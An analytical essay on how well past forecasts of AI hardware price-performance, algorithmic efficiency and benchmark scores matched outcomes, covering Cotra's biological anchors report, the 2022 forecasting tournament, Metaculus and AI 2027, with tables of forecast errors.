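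Companies can also track their progress with models they have not released. METR used such data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate, but data from unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. Outsiders cannot check the full case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

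In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A forecaster would extend Google's index in a straight line, but would have to decide whether the recent acceleration in Anthropic's index will last.

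Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, has since given AI more of the credit. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). This is compatible with the October finding if the gains came later, or if help from AI made up for slower growth in other inputs. In the second case, the index could stay on its old trend even though its causes had changed completely.

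## What forecasters predicted for hardware and for algorithms, and what happened

A few people have published forecasts of AI's inputs. The most useful forecasts come from people who predicted both hardware and algorithms, because a difference in accuracy between the two can't then come from one group being better at forecasting. The best known of these is from 2020.

### Cotra's biological anchors report

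Early forecasters of human-level AI compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the economy, with the methods of 2020. Cotra based these guesses on biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime or that all animals performed during evolution. To estimate when someone could afford the training, Cotra then forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend and how much better algorithms would reduce the compute needed.

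According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and the compute requirement to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological anchor. These rates are equivalent to yearly gains of 32 percent in price-performance and 22 to 41 percent in algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra's hardware rate of 32 percent a year was about right. Hadshar's later post *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch AI trend of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or 26 percent, a year for the best GPUs, and the newer figure for AI chips is 49 percent. Compounded over five years, Cotra's rate would be 1.3 times too high by the GPU trend and 1.8 times too low by the AI chip figure.

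The forecast for algorithmic progress was much further off. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), summarises the forecast as 30 percent a year and compares it with the standard estimate of 200 percent, a threefold gain each year. Over five years, that gap compounds to a 65-fold error, or 4.2 natural log units.

Cotra forecast the level of hardware prices less accurately than their rate of change. In the 2020 report, Cotra predicted that a dollar would buy 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the best GPU already provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ per dollar in 2023. Cotra raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in a 2022 update and gave three reasons. Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 used as a reference, large companies paid between a third and half of the rental price, and developers now used about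 half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raise the estimate 6- to 14-fold. They mostly concern what computing already cost when Cotra was writing or soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have forecast the trend.

### Why the algorithmic rate was too low

Cotra started from OpenAI's finding that the training compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and from a summary of Grace's six domains that gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test, but had no transformative model to practise on. Progress might also require solving several partly separate problems, such as vision and language.

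Cotra used a rate of about 0.26 log units a year, a cautious reduction from the AlexNet rate of 0.52. The true rate was 1.10, if the standard estimate is right. The reduction therefore caused about a third of the error, and the AlexNet figure caused the rest. Alexander blames the choice of an easy target, on which measured progress is slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who reviewed Hadshar's comparison, had objected that efficiency on existing tests also leaves out entirely new capabilities, which would be a reason to adjust the rate upwards.

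Bad luck after 2020 is not a plausible explanation for the error. Applying Farmer and Lafond's error formula to a 30 percent trend, with seven years of data and the volatility typical of trends that fast, gives a standard deviation of 0.83 log units after five years, and the actual error was five times that. The standard threefold estimate also covers 2012 to 2023, which implies that the rate in Cotra's report was already too low for the years before the report.

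Cotra had warned readers about both forecasts. Cotra described the hardware forecasts as the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because they were made without reading the industry's own forecasts or interviewing hardware experts. Cotra also reported spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, which may partly explain the larger error on algorithms.

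### The effect on the median date

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and the 2022 update moved it to 2040. Alexander thinks the rate of algorithmic progress is most of the reason even 2040 now looks late. By Alexander's figures, the forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold each year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a log scale.

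A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (as forecast) | 22 |
| 8.3-fold (only the algorithmic rate corrected) | 13 |
| 10.7-fold (everything corrected) | 12 |

Cotra expected growth to slow in later decades, so the report's dates are later than those in the table. But the table shows why the algorithmic rate mattered more than the tenfold error in the level of hardware prices. A factor of ten equals less than two years of growth at the forecast rate, whereas a wrong rate adds to the error every year.

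Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's and adds AI's help with research, had a similar problem. It predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox compared the model with newer data and found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold as in the model. Correcting this moved the date to late 2034. Crox also added a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and averaging over several scenarios, Crox arrived at 2030. Alexander credits the 2030 date to the new growth rates, but they produced only about half of the shift.

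The date is a poor test of the rates. Kokotajlo pointed out that the assumed compute requirement is the most important and most subjective input, and that changing it alone could give a median of about 2030. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had estimated the algorithmic rate correctly, social pressure might have led to changes in other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. Nobody can test this, but it is a reason not to assume that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have produced the right date.

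Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised Cotra's model as too confident in its conclusions because it used single fixed values, not ranges, for the halving times of prices and algorithms. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance of a date as early as the median forecasters now commonly give.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered both hardware and algorithmic progress. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on various global risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Question 47 was about the lowest price of a given computing speed at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 48 was about how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved since AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030.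 About 31 superforecasters answered each question.

Hadshar converted the units of the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts and got a median of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ (roughly a 90 percent interval). Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already six times the median and nearly three times the top of the range. The question asked for retail prices, but even tripling the forecast to allow for bulk discounts would leave it at half of Epoch AI's figure. Some teams had used old price data and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in 2024 than it did when they made their forecasts.

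For the longer term, the superforecasters expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, an 18 percent yearly gain in price-performance. That forecast runs to 2050, so nobody can score it yet.

Their median forecast for training efficiency implied that the required compute would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, an efficiency gain of 54 percent a year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a range of 23 to 58 percent a year for the superforecasters and 41 to 70 percent for the experts. The post's two ranges for Epoch AI's 2023 model both extend to at least 4.5-fold a year.

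The forecasters explained their caution in their notes. One team calculated that the AlexNet trend would take the total gain from 44-fold in 2019 to 382-fold by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others doubted that such growth could last, since progress had been "lumpy" and researchers were now more interested in large models than in efficient ones. One team noticed that nobody had submitted a new entry to OpenAI's public record of efficient models. Another concluded that stagnation was as plausible as continued exponential growth.

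The efficiency question is hard to score because that record has had so few updates. If progress continues at the past rate OpenAI estimated, with a halving time of 16 months, the superforecasters' figure for the gain between 2024 and 2030 will be too low by a factor of 1.7. If the halving time is nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, it will be too low by a factor of 19. Hadshar also warns that ImageNet is a narrow task, so the forecasts may not represent what people expected of AI generally.

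The superforecasters' largest practical mistake was about spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had cost about $50 million in 2022. Using their forecasts for prices, spending and efficiency in Cotra's model moves its median from 2050 to about 2090. The delay comes mainly from prices and spending, and their efficiency forecast was more optimistic than Cotra's.

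### Benchmark scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results and gives no score for either the price question or the efficiency question. It does report four questions about AI capabilities, with the probability that each group had given to what happened:

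| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, disease and climate, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts made them much more accurate, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

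The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their errors on AI.

An earlier contest also covered both hardware and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy commissioned its questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on computing. Pooling all the questions concealed these errors because they went in opposite directions.

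Some of the errors on benchmarks were small. For example, the median forecast for the best score in February 2023 on COCO, an object-detection test, was 63.5, and the actual score was 65.4. The computing questions covered GPU price-performance and the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Forecasts were no less accurate over longer horizons, although most of the horizons compared were about two years or less. About 70 percent of the forecasts beat a uniform guess over the allowed range, but they scored below Metaculus's average for questions of this type.

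More recent benchmark forecasts have been too high. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 about AI automating AI research, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of that year. It reached 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88 percent by the end of 2025. It was 81 percent. These forecasters may have overcorrected for past underestimates, or the problems still unsolved may have been unusually hard.

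Surveys about more distant events can't be scored yet, but their answers have changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These answers are weak evidence about the underlying rates of progress because they are unstable and differ so much for two similar milestones.

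### Lifland's rates and AI 2027

In May 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, collected evidence on software and compute to update the scenario's timelines. The software evidence gave quite different rates:

- DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, 21 months later, which implies a gain of at least 2.8-fold a year.
- Comparisons among Alibaba's Qwen models gave 3-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge and science, and over 10-fold for mathematics and programming.
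- A rough estimate for post-training techniques alone was 10-fold a year.

Lifland first estimated software's contribution at about 4-fold, then raised the estimate to 6.3-fold because some improvements save more compute in larger runs, but was very unsure how big that adjustment should be. Two other researchers suggested that software and compute contributed about equally, which would put software's contribution at about 4.5-fold.

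Lifland's hardware forecast was for total training compute, which depends on spending as well as price-performance. Lifland expected it to grow 4.5-fold a year until 2027 and then slow to 1.55-fold between 2028 and 2031, as companies reached the limits of what they could invest. AI 2027 had assumed growth of about 5-fold a year, from 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the best internal model in May 2025 to 2 × 10²⁸ in May 2027. Lifland also expected the number of researchers at leading companies to grow more slowly from 2028, which would slow the algorithmic progress made by people.

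*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's authors, found that the predicted quantities moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace overall in its first year. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the higher figures suggest that the compute predictions came closer than most of the others. The time horizon for programming tasks was an exception, moving at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's central trajectory.

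This is the clearest sign in AI 2027's record that inputs are easier to forecast than results, but it comes from one year, and the authors graded their own predictions. It also doesn't isolate algorithmic progress, because benchmark scores and revenue also depend on compute and many other things.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate programming. The model assumed that growth in training compute and the research workforce would slow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within three months Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved the median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-2026, the group considered the method seriously flawed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated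 programming, or whether any does, and that people disagree about whether the trend should speed up as effective compute grows.

### The forecasts and their errors

The table includes the forecasts of rates and levels for which some later measurement exists. Errors in yearly rates are compounded over five years unless the table gives another period.

| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
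|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Price-performance | 32% a year | 26% to 49% a year | 1.3 times too high to 1.8 times too low |
| Cotra | 2020 | FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 | At least 10 times too low |
| Cotra | 2022 | FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 | At least 1.1 times too low |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | FLOP per dollar in 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 | At least 6 times too low |
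| Cotra | 2020 | Algorithmic efficiency | About 30% a year | 3-fold a year (disputed) | 65 times too low |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Image-recognition efficiency, 2024–2030 | 54% a year | 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year in the past | 1.7 to 19 times too low by 2030, if past rates continue |
| Davidson | 2023 | Effective compute | 2.5-fold a year | About 12-fold a year | 4.8 times too low after one year |
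| AI 2027 | 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | 7 points too high |
| Lifland | 2025 | Algorithmic efficiency | 6.3-fold a year | Best guess 10-fold, range 2 to 50 | Unknown |

The size of Cotra's error on algorithms depends on which measurement we accept as the outcome:

| If the true rate was | Cotra's 30 percent a year was, after five years |
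|---|---|
| 12 percent a year (Whitfill's correction for differences between laboratories) | 2.1 times too high |
| 1.57-fold a year (small models trained in September 2026) | 2.6 times too low |
| 3-fold a year (standard estimate) | 65 times too low |
| 10-fold a year (Ho's best guess) | 27,000 times too low |

If the estimate in the first row is right, Cotra's algorithmic forecast was nearly as accurate as the hardware forecast, but most other methods give faster progress. One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that leaked test questions and training aimed at the tests had inflated its estimate, but still thought a threefold figure was too low for the cost of catching up with an existing model.

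Hardware measurements also disagree, but much less. Over five years, Epoch AI's two hardware trends give results that differ by a factor of 2.3, while the first and last rows for algorithms give results that differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

### How many comparisons there are

Of these forecasts, only Cotra's report gives separate rates for hardware and algorithms and is old enough to score on both. Davidson's model builds on it and shares its low estimate of algorithmic progress, so it is not an independent second case. The 2022 tournament can be scored on hardware but not on algorithms, because there is no agreed outcome for algorithms. Metaculus forecasters erred in opposite directions on computing and benchmarks, but nobody asked them to forecast training efficiency.

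One complete pair of hardware and algorithmic forecasts is not enough to show that forecasters are better at one than the other. If they were equally good at both, the algorithmic error would be the larger one about half the time. Under that assumption, it takes at least six independent pairs for the probability that every pair favors the same side, whichever side that is, to fall below 5 percent. Adding more people to a tournament does not add independent pairs, because the participants see the same data and share arguments. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that too few AI forecasts in general have resolved to judge how well calibrated the forecasters are.

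The tournament's questions for 2030 could provide a second pair, but only if someone measures by then how much compute it takes to match AlexNet.
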